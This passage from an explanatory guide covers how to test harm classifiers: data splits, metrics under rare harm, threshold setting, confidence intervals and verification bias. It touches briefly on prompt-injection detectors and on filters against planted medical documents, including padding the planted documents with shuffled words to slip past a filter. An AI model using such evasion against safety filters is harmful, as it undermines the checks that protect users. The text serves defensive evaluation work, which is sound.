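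Wang and colleagues also looked at what their probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same random splits, usually above 95%. They then had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When the team rephrased the innocent versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

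The bread experiment is strong evidence that the probes relied on the form of the question. The rephrasing experiment is weaker evidence, because the probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign, including harmful ones, and so would have classified rephrased innocent prompts correctly whatever they had learned. Each probe was trained on only one source of harmful prompts, so the study is better evidence against narrow training than against probes in general.

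### Holding out the future

The case for splitting by date comes mainly from research on Android malware. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. In ten-fold cross-validation, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of related programs. Cross-validation nearly always puts some member of each family in the training data, whereas new families keep appearing once a detector is in use.

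They proposed three rules for a fair split:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test.
- Within each test period, the harmful and benign apps must come from the same span of time.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share expected in use.

The second rule is easy to overlook. If the malware in a collection is older than the benign apps, a detector can learn to treat any app that uses a recent Android function as safe. Breaking this rule raised the two scores from 0.58 and 0.32 to 0.77 and 0.65.

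*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended study by some of the same researchers, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin, one of the original two detectors, scored 0.85 in cross-validation but 0.47 when the data were split by date. A neural network using the same kind of features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. But this time, breaking the second rule gave 0.30 for Drebin and 0.37 for the network, so it made Drebin look worse and left the network about the same. A faulty split doesn't always raise a classifier's score, and it can produce a figure that corresponds to no real situation.

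The choice of split can change which classifier looks best. In the 2018 study, Drebin and the neural network performed about equally well in cross-validation, but the network did better on later apps, scoring 0.64 against Drebin's 0.58. In the longer 2024 test, Drebin did better.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Six detectors that read each app's code and declared permissions had F1 scores of about 89 to 92 out of 100 when the training and test apps came from the same period. The scores fell to between 39 and 44 on apps from somewhat later and to between 28 and 36 on apps from much later, with large swings between years. The detectors' ability to rank apps, measured by AUC, declined less. For one detector, AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.84 over the longest gap, while F1 fell from 92 to 36. Some of the loss in F1 therefore probably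 came from thresholds that no longer suited the new apps, which developers can fix more easily than a poor ranking.

Other kinds of malware seem to change more slowly. Kan and colleagues found milder declines for Windows programs and PDF files. Similarly, *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 score of EMBER, an established detector, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over a test period of about eighteen months. Both scores are for data from after the training cutoff, so they don't show how far performance had already fallen from its level on a random split.

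Following the rules about dates is not enough to make results comparable. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that followed these rules and covered the same years. Five detectors all scored higher on one than on the other. The easier dataset took its malware and its benign apps from different sources, and counted an app as malware only if 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while the other required four. The stricter threshold may have excluded malware that is hard to detect.

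The datasets also used different kinds of date. An attacker can alter the date stored in an app's code, and old malware often reappears years later. When Chow and colleagues used the same rules to rebuild one dataset from the same archive as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, they got different mixtures of malware families. They recommend using the date an app was published in the store, because that is when users and antivirus products would have encountered it.

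### Holding out chemical and biological families

Chemical and biological data contain families too. Chemists often make a series of compounds around one scaffold, the core of rings and links that remains after removing the side chains. Compounds in a series tend to have similar effects, so a model can predict the toxicity of one from the others without having learned anything general about toxicity. A scaffold split keeps all compounds with the same scaffold together, in either the training set or the test set. Developers split proteins, and the DNA that encodes them, by grouping similar sequences and holding out whole groups.

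Both methods depend on how someone chooses to divide the groups. Two scaffolds can differ by a single atom, so a scaffold split may leave close relatives on both sides. Two proteins can have the same function despite having very different sequences. The right division also depends on the claim being tested. A developer who claims that a DNA screening tool recognises new variants of known toxins should hold out variants, while one who claims that it recognises new kinds of toxin should hold out whole families.

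### Choosing what to hold out

The following procedure draws these lessons together.

1. **Write down what will be new in use.** A chat service will meet new users every day and new styles of attack every few weeks. A hospital buying a scanner tool will have new patients, new machines and new staff.
2. **Record where each input came from.** Useful fields include the source dataset, the author, account or patient, the template, the family and the date. Developers can't add a history afterwards. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal change over time.
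3. **Find near-duplicates across the whole collection before splitting it.** Searching within each source is not enough, because copies can sit in two sources. Keep each cluster on one side.
4. **Hold out whole groups, at the broadest level that will be new.** If both the source and the period will be new, the test should use later data from unseen sources, even though this leaves fewer examples.
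5. **Make every other choice on the training groups alone.** This covers the vocabulary, the selection of features, the settings and the threshold. Kamol and colleagues, for example, built their list of app features only from the earliest training data. Fomin chose which layer to use for some of the language models by their accuracy on the held-out datasets, which will have made those results slightly too good.
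6. **Try to get a good score by cheating.** Train a classifier to name the source, and another on nothing but length or word counts. If either does well, replace the harmful content with innocent content in the same form and see whether the flags go away.
7. **Report each held-out group separately, next to the random-split score.** An average can hide a group on which the classifier fails completely. Fomin's probes caught 98.9% of one set of attacks when built on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them when built on the smallest model tested.

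The time gap between the training and test data should reflect how often the classifier will be retrained. A spam filter that its developers retrain every week will usually have seen last week's campaigns, so a test that hides a whole year of spam would understate how well it works. The developers should instead train on everything up to a given week, test on the next week, and repeat. A classifier that will run unchanged for two years should be tested with a longer gap.

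### What the strictest split cannot show

Any split only rearranges data already collected. If the data contains no examples of a certain harm, the test score does not depend on whether the classifier would catch it. Labelling mistakes that run through the whole collection also end up in both the training and test sets, however the data is split.

Ordinary traffic is often missing from the data too. The share of benign prompts that Fomin's probes wrongly flagged ranged from 0.4% on one unseen dataset of everyday instructions to about 17% on the Enron emails. A service with a million benign inputs a day would get 4,000 false flags at the lower rate and about 170,000 at the higher one, and its operator could not determine from the study which rate to expect.

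Leaving out groups also tests the training procedure more than the classifier a developer would release. Each of the 17 probes was trained on a different set of data, and the released probe would normally be an eighteenth, trained on all of it. That probe would probably do at least as well on new sources, but there is no dataset left to check this. Fomin also notes that a small gap is little evidence of how the classifier would perform against attackers who study it and adapt to it.

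Held-out groups also become less reliable as a test with repeated use. A developer who revises the classifier after each look at the results will gradually fit it to those groups, even without training on them, and will need new data to measure the overfitting.

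## Choosing a metric and a threshold when harmful inputs are rare

A held-out test produces a score and a label for every test input. Developers must then summarise the results in a few figures and choose the threshold at which the classifier flags inputs. Many common metrics work well when there are about as many harmful inputs as benign ones, but are misleading when harmful ones are rare.

### Metrics at a single threshold

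Accuracy, as the running example showed, rewards a classifier that never flags anything. F1 avoids this by leaving out the benign inputs that the classifier correctly ignored:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. It therefore gives false positives and missed harmful inputs equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. F1 also depends heavily on the mix of inputs in the test set, because precision does.

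Suppose we test the classifier in the running example on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign inputs. It flags 9,500 of the harmful ones and 100 of the benign ones, so its precision is 9,500 / 9,600, or 99%, compared with 0.94% in the original traffic.

| | Half of inputs harmful | One in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 0.94% |
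| F1 | 0.97 | 0.019 |

Accuracy is higher in the second column even though almost every flag is wrong. Some researchers report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for harmful inputs with the F1 for benign ones. When harmful inputs are rare, the benign F1 is usually close to 1. The running example has a macro-F1 of 0.51, and a classifier that flagged nothing would score 0.50.

### Metrics across all thresholds

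The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. Neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on the base rate, so the curve is the same for both columns of the table. AUC is therefore convenient for comparing results from test sets with different base rates, but it is not enough on its own to calculate precision.

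AUC also gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but a service where harmful inputs are rare may be able to use only rates of 1% or less. In the running example, suppose classifier A ranks all 100 harmful inputs just below the top 1% of benign inputs. Classifier B ranks 50 harmful inputs above every benign one and scatters the other 50 at random. A has an AUC of 0.99 and B only 0.75. But at any false positive rate below 1%, A catches no harmful inputs, while B can catch half of them with no false positives.

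The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it is roughly the average precision, which is calculated by going down the list from the highest score, computing the precision at each harmful input, and averaging the results. A's area is about 0.005 and B's is about 0.50, so this metric reverses their order.

The maximum area under the precision-recall curve is 1. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random ranking has an area equal to the share of inputs that are harmful. That share is 0.5 on a half-and-half test set and 0.0001 in the running example, so an area of 0.3 would be worse than chance in the first case and 3,000 times the chance level in the second.

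### Thirteen events in 2,423 records

A classifier for a rare outcome can have a high ROC AUC and a low precision-recall area. In *Machine learning for Alzheimer’s disease progression under extreme class imbalance*, Akinwumi, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to predict who would move to a worse diagnosis within 24 months, such as from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. Only 13 of the 2,423 people in their data did. In five-fold cross-validation, the better of their two main models had a ROC AUC of 0.912 and a precision-recall area of 0.051.

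Both figures describe the same ranking, though the first looks much better than the second. An AUC of 0.912 means that, on average, a person who got worse ranked above 91.2% of the 2,410 people who did not, and below the other 8.8%, or about 212 people. If all 13 cases were at that average position, a doctor working down the list would meet about 212 false alarms before reaching them. Precision would then be 13 out of 225, or about 6%.

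An area of 0.051 still reflects some ability to predict. A random ranking would score about 0.005, the share of people who were cases (13 of 2,423, or 0.54%), so the model did nearly ten times better than chance on this measure. That might be enough to decide whom to invite to a study, but it is far too weak for a diagnosis. At the threshold that gave the best F1, the model flagged 42 people, of whom three got worse, and missed the other ten cases. With only 13 cases, these figures are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the area runs from 0.024 to 0.122.

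Easy cases may also have raised the AUC. The 2,410 people included some who already had Alzheimer's disease at the start and so could not get worse under the study's definition. Starting diagnosis was one of the model's most influential inputs, so the model could raise its AUC by ranking these people as least likely to get worse, even though doctors would not need its help with them. Similarly, developers can raise a safety classifier's AUC by adding obviously harmless inputs to the test set.

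### The dispute over precision-recall area

Many researchers take cases like this as proof that precision-recall area is the better metric whenever one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier, who are among the best-known advocates of precision-recall plots, simulated two classifiers with the same AUC of 0.8. The first ranked more of its true positives near the top. At 50% recall, the second produced 160 false positives from 1,000 benign inputs and 1,600 from 10,000. Its precision fell from about 76% to 24%, but its ROC curve did not change. The precision-recall plots showed both this fall in precision and the difference between the two classifiers.

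Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared how well five programs found microRNA genes, which code for short regulatory molecules, in a worm's genome. Of the 13,555 candidates, 111 were true genes. RNAmicro had the highest AUC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area (0.106, against 0.054).

These results show that AUC can hide large differences near the top of a ranking, but not that rarity is the reason. In the simulation, precision-recall area was higher for the classifier with the stronger top ranks even when the classes were balanced.

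McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that precision-recall area is generally better for rare classes. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

AUC = 1 − average of f

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (f / flag rate)

Here b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. Both averages run over thresholds set at the scores of the harmful inputs. They differ only in the fixed factor 1 − b and the division by the flag rate. Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few inputs.

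To see how strong this weighting is, suppose a classifier ranks 10,000 inputs and the only two harmful ones are in positions 2 and 1,001. Moving either one up by one place raises AUC by 0.00005. Moving the first to the top raises the precision-recall area from 0.25 to 0.50, while moving the second to position 1,000 raises it by about a millionth.

The weighting in precision-recall area can also disadvantage groups in which harm is rarer. In a simulation by McDermott and colleagues, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the version of a model with the best overall precision-recall area improved the model for the first group and, in the more realistic set-up, made it worse for the second. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and closer to the predicted pattern where the rates differed more. A chat service that selects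 classifiers this way might therefore favour the languages or topics in which harmful requests are most common.

McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that repeated the claim they reject. Of those papers, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. McDermott and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, or when misses are especially harmful. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are the main problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive experiments.

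The mathematics supports McDermott and colleagues' main point, that the choice between AUC and precision-recall area should depend on which part of the ranking matters. When harm is rare, the top of the ranking often matters most, because a service can't handle the false flags that a lower threshold would bring. Precision-recall area is then probably more useful. Their advice to use AUC when misses are serious has less support than their theorems, since AUC gives a false positive rate of 50% as much weight as one of 0.1%, and few services could run at 50%. The dispute is also more about the areas than the curves, and McDermott and colleagues accept that a precision-recall curve can be a good way to show people how a classifier will behave in use.

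### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Once developers know roughly how many false flags the service can handle, they can measure recall at the corresponding false positive rate and ignore the rest of the ROC curve. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, did this for detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tries to override a language model's instructions. In one test, on 339 attacks and 339 benign prompts that contained suspicious wording, a simple detector based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.923 but a recall of only 23% at a 1% false positive rate.

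This metric needs many benign examples. One percent of 339 is about three prompts, so the 23% depends on the scores of a few prompts. Another of the study's test sets had only 40 benign prompts, so a 1% limit allows no false flags on that set.

A false positive rate of 1% may also be far too high, as it is in the running example. Developers should choose the rate according to the expected base rate and the consequences of a false flag, and may need to report recall at 0.1% or 0.01%.

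*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of metric can reverse a design decision. It compared language models classifying text directly with the same models writing out some reasoning first. The models included Llama-3-8B, which the team trained further on safety examples, and Qwen2.5-32B, which they used without further training. The figures are averages over nine safety tests.

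| | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, direct | 76.9% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, with reasoning | 80.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 80.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 24.1% |

Both models were more accurate with reasoning, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it for both. But at the default threshold, the Llama model with reasoning flagged 15.3% of safe texts, and it lost most of its recall when the threshold was raised to reduce that to 1%.

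Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. With reasoning, most of the Llama model's scores, including many of the wrong ones, were below 0.1 or above 0.9. In one example from the untrained model, a safe prompt's score rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the reasoning went on. A higher threshold can't remove such errors without also removing correct flags, because both have scores near the maximum.

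The effect was common but not universal. Without the extra training, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7% when it reasoned. On a different task, checking whether answers about covid matched their sources, reasoning raised another model's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. The models were small or medium-sized, and newer ones may behave differently. Averaging the scores from the two methods gave Qwen2.5-32B an accuracy of 82.2% and a recall of 33.0%, which kept most of both advantages but required running the model twice.

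Recall also depends on how the model expresses its score. In most of these tests, the team calculated scores from the probabilities the model gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe". When they instead asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100, its average recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 30.6% to 10.0% without reasoning, and from 16.8% to 15.5% with reasoning. The team suggests that the stated values were too coarse to set the threshold precisely.

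### Calibration

Calibration concerns the actual values of the scores, whereas the metrics so far depend on their order or on which side of a threshold they fall. For example, if a classifier is calibrated, 5% of the inputs it scores at 5% are harmful. Developers need calibration if they want to treat a score as a probability.

Good calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that gave every input in the running example a score of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell harmful inputs from benign ones. A classifier can also rank inputs well but be badly calibrated. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier research showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that a simple rescaling of their scores after training helps. This rescaling keeps the inputs in the same order, so AUC and recall at a given false positive rate stay the same.

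The Brier score, a common measure that partly reflects calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The better model in the study by Akinwumi and colleagues scored 0.0055, slightly worse than the 0.0053 that a model would have scored by giving all 2,423 people the same probability, 0.54%. Akinwumi and colleagues attribute their low scores mainly to the rarity of the outcome.

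Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, and it is well calibrated on that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an input is harmful. If only one input in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, the developers have to divide those odds by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 0.09%. This correction assumes that the proportions of harmful and benign inputs have changed since training, but the kinds of inputs in each group have not.

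### Setting the threshold from costs

If the scores are calibrated for real traffic, developers can derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the input is benign. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

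p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a miss costs $10,000. If a flag only sends the input to a reviewer, and a false flag wastes $1 of their time, the threshold is 1 / 10,001, or about 0.01%. If a flag blocks a customer, and a false flag costs $100 in lost business, the threshold is 100 / 10,100, or about 1%.

In the running example, the 100 harmful inputs would cost $1,000,000 without the classifier. With it, the five misses cost $50,000. The 9,999 false flags add $9,999 if flags go to reviewers, for a total of about $60,000. If flags block customers, they add $999,900, and the total of about $1,050,000 is worse than having no classifier. The operator would need to raise the threshold before using this classifier to block anyone.

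The choice between the two imaginary classifiers, which the two areas ranked in opposite orders, also depends on how bad a missed harmful input is compared with a false flag. A has to raise about 9,999 false flags to catch all 100 harmful inputs, while B raises none but misses 50 of them.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.005 | 0.50 |
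| Total cost if a false flag costs $1 | $9,999 | $500,000 |
| Total cost if a false flag costs $100 | $999,900 | $500,000 |

A is much better when flags go to reviewers, and B is better when flags block customers. Harm is equally rare in both cases, so rarity alone can't determine which area under the curve to trust.

Developers often have to guess how much harm a miss would do, especially for a weapons request that might lead to nothing or to many deaths. They can calculate the threshold for a range of guesses and see how much the decisions change, if at all. Kumar and Sahaym used the rule in the form 1 / (1 + ρ), where ρ is a harm ratio that the operator has to state, for their filter against planted documents. It altered no decision in 12 of 26 test conditions. They explain that when a giveaway feature pushes scores to the extremes, every rule for setting the threshold selects the same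 documents.

### Setting the threshold from reviewers' capacity

Many services have a fixed number of reviewers, who can't read every input that the cost rule would flag. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and its reviewers can read 1,000. The operator can set the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 0.1% of recent traffic. This requires no labels or calibrated scores, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the inputs.

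Capacity also limits the classifier's precision. If 100 inputs a day are harmful, even a perfect classifier would have a precision of only 10% on 1,000 flags. One that puts 60 of the 100 harmful inputs in the top 1,000 has a recall of 60% and a precision of 6%. The number of harmful inputs in the top 1,000 is the figure to compare between classifiers, and is a form of what Saito and Rehmsmeier call early retrieval.

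Developers can use the cost rule to check whether their review capacity is sensible. Suppose inputs just below the threshold each have a 1% chance of being harmful, and a miss costs $10,000. Reviewing one more of these inputs would cost about $1 in reviewer time and save $100 on average, so the service should hire more reviewers.

The operator also has to decide how to handle growth in traffic. If the threshold stays fixed and traffic doubles, reviewers will receive about 2,000 flags a day and fall behind. If they instead read only the 1,000 highest-scoring inputs each day, their workload will stay the same, but the threshold will rise and recall will probably fall.

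### Fixing the threshold before the final test

Whichever rule developers use, they should set the threshold before they see the final test results. Otherwise they can fit the threshold to the test data, even if the classifier never trained on them. Suppose a test set has 20 harmful inputs, and a developer sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. Measured recall will be 100% however bad the classifier is. If new harmful inputs come from the same source, each has on average a one in 21 chance of scoring below all 20, so expected recall on new inputs is about 95%. The threshold may also be so low that the classifier flags most benign inputs.

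Akinwumi and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score using the same predictions they then used to measure its performance. The result of three true and 39 false flags is therefore probably somewhat better than it would be on new data, although they present it only as an illustration.

Akinrele and Gowda were more careful with their main results. They chose each threshold on separate validation data, froze it, and then ran all the tests. But the quality of a threshold depends on the data used to choose it, and they maximised macro-F1 on 108 attacks and 41 benign prompts, a mixture very different from traffic in which attacks are rare. They did not use the frozen thresholds for their figures for recall at 1% false positives. They read those off the ROC curve for the test data, so the figures show what a detector could do with its threshold set exactly right for that data.

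A filter can have a high AUC and still miss nearly all harmful inputs at the threshold it uses. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical documents with shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones. Their filter still had an AUC of 0.953 on these documents, but it missed 98.6% of them at the threshold they had set. It would have missed 32.1% at a threshold matched to 5% false positives.

False positive rates can also differ from their targets. Kumar and Sahaym tested two published filters with thresholds meant to give 1% false positives on clean documents, and one produced 0.3% and the other 10.3%. Twelve of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed did not report the false positive rate at the threshold used, so readers could not have noticed such an error.

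Developers need three separate sets of data: one for training the classifier, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test. The data for setting the threshold should include recent ordinary traffic if possible, since most false flags will come from that traffic. If the final test shows that the threshold is wrong, developers can change it, but they will need new data to measure how well the classifier performs at the new threshold.

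## How many examples are needed, and how to count the misses

After fixing the threshold, testers measure recall and the false positive rate on the final test set. Both are estimates from a sample, so they vary by chance, and recall varies most when the sample contains few harmful inputs. Harmful inputs that the classifier misses in real traffic are harder to count because they are scattered among a vast number of benign ones.

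### Confidence intervals

Suppose a classifier catches 19 of 20 harmful test inputs. Its measured recall is 95%, but another 20 inputs from the same source might give 85% or 100%. A confidence interval is a range of values for the true recall that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true recall.

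The usual formula for a share is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured share and n is the number of examples. It works well for large samples but badly for small ones, especially if p is near 0 or 1. If a classifier catches all 20 harmful inputs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the classifier never misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests. Even with 100 examples, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. The Clopper-Pearson interval is also safe but tends to be wider than necessary.

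| Harmful inputs caught | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 95 of 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 93.6% to 96.4% | 93.5% to 96.2% |

Only the harmful examples in a test set affect the confidence interval for recall, however large the set is. Akinwumi and colleagues had 2,423 records but only 13 cases, so each case changed recall by 7.7 percentage points. If a model caught three of the 13 cases, its recall would be 23%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 8% to 50%.

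Percentages can also hide how small the counts are. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) replayed 150,454 real inputs through two arrangements of a safety filter and reports that harmful responses rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%. Those rates imply an increase of about two responses, from 118 to 120.

### Zero errors and the rule of three

When a test finds no errors at all, testers can use a simpler bound. If the true miss rate is m and the examples are independent, the chance of no misses in n examples is (1 − m)^n. The bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

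m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation is known as the rule of three. With zero misses in 50 harmful examples, the miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so recall could be as low as 94.2%. This bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to 7.1%. For a one-sided bound at 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

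The same rule applies to false flags. A false positive rate of 0.05% would give the running example a precision of about 16%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, testers need about 6,000 benign examples with no false flags. With one false flag, they need about 9,500, and with two, about 12,600.

A classifier must be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. With a true false positive rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, it would still have only a 55% chance of getting through 6,000 examples without a false flag. Testers should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of examples. They should also fix the number in advance, because adding examples until the bound falls below the limit gives a poor classifier several chances to pass. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250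 patients. Zero liver events would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000, but the planners expected a few events anyway and added comparison groups.

The rule can also show that a claim of absence lacks support. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. Under one criterion, 981 candidates never appeared in the normal samples, but there were enough samples to support a claim of absence for only eight.

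### Near-duplicates and cross-validation

These formulas assume that the examples are independent, and near-duplicates are not. The earlier case had 1,000 harmful prompts written from 100 templates. If the classifier catches them all, the rule of three gives a miss rate of at most 0.3%. But if the classifier always treats the ten prompts from a template alike, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the limit is 3%.

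Between these extremes, the effective number of examples is

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of examples in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 180. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that estimates the effect from the results themselves. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. The test's 9,622 questions were therefore worth only about 1,000 independent ones.

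Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the correction is unreliable in small samples. It also fails if the classifier makes no errors, because the results then contain no information about the correlation. It is safest to count each group as one example.

Cross-validation lets developers test on every example they have, but it doesn't create new ones. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on new data, using both brain scans and simulations. With about 100 examples, cross-validation had roughly a 5% chance of overestimating accuracy by ten or more percentage points, and the same chance of underestimating it by that much. If the 100 results had been independent coin tosses, there would still have been roughly a 5% chance of an error of seven or more points in each direction.

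Developers often use the spread of results across the parts of the dataset as an error bar. But the classifiers for different parts share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, these error bars were at best about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) repeated the exercise for the AUC of drug activity predictions and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

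When results vary this much, developers can easily mistake luck for progress. Varoquaux rearranged the labels on a set of brain scans so that no method should have scored above 50%, then ran almost 50 standard versions of the analysis. With all 12 scanning sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, one version reached 71%. If a developer had reported only that version, the classifier would have seemed to work.

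### Verification bias

Unlike a prepared test set, live traffic is unlabeled, so testers have to find the harmful inputs first, and they usually check only what the classifier flagged. This causes verification bias, the error that arises when the classifier's result affects whether anyone checks the true answer. Reviewers who read only the flagged inputs would calculate a recall of 100% for any classifier that caught at least one harmful input, no matter how many it missed.

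Checking a few of the inputs the classifier didn't flag helps, but less than one might expect. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, imagine 500 people who have a cancer scan. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

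The standard correction scales each group's biopsy results up to the full group. Two thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans gives 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 with normal scans gives 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. But this estimate depends heavily on a few biopsies. If two of the 40 people biopsied after normal scans had cancer, instead of five, it would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%.

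The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 people because they had symptoms, cancer is probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make the corrected sensitivity too low. Testers can check for this by comparing the people who had a biopsy with those who didn't. A chat service would make the same mistake if it treated the unflagged messages that users complained about as typical of all unflagged messages.

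### Labelling a random sample of unflagged inputs

A random sample avoids this problem. Lawyers use random samples when they search large document collections for a court case. They call the share of relevant documents among those left unreviewed "elusion". *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) gives the formula FN / (FN + TN), where FN counts the misses and TN the items correctly left out. In the running example, elusion is 5 in 989,906, or about 0.0005%.

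Suppose a classifier catches 95 harmful inputs and leaves about 990,000 inputs unflagged. If testers label 3,000 random unflagged inputs and find none harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged inputs could still be harmful. That would be about 990 misses, so recall could be as low as 95 / (95 + 990), or 9%. To lower the upper bound to five misses, testers would need to label about 594,000 unflagged inputs and find none harmful.

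The rule of three assumes an endless supply of inputs. If testers care only about this one batch, about 390,000 labels with no misses found would rule out six or more misses in the batch, because they would have checked a large part of it. But if the batch contains five misses, a sample that large has only an 8% chance of including none of them.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to the base rate. Testers need roughly 73 harmful inputs to estimate a recall of about 95% to within five points. To find that many, they would have to label about 7,300 random inputs at a base rate of 1%, and about 730,000 at 0.01%.

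Legal teams often sample 2,399 documents, a number that *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) attributes to a margin of error of two percentage points on elusion. Suppose a team retrieves 10,000 relevant documents and finds nothing relevant in a sample of 2,399 from the remaining 90,000. It has missed at most about 110, so recall is at least 98.9%. Low elusion is weak evidence of high recall when harm is rare. In the running example, finding no harmful inputs in a sample of the same size would still allow for as many as about 1,240 misses and a recall as low as 7%.

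The sample must also cover everything the system let through. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object to legal reviews that test only one stage of a search. If a keyword search finds 70% of relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of those, overall recall is 42%. If a filter decides which messages a classifier sees, a sample of the messages the classifier judged harmless will contain none of the harmful messages that the filter missed.

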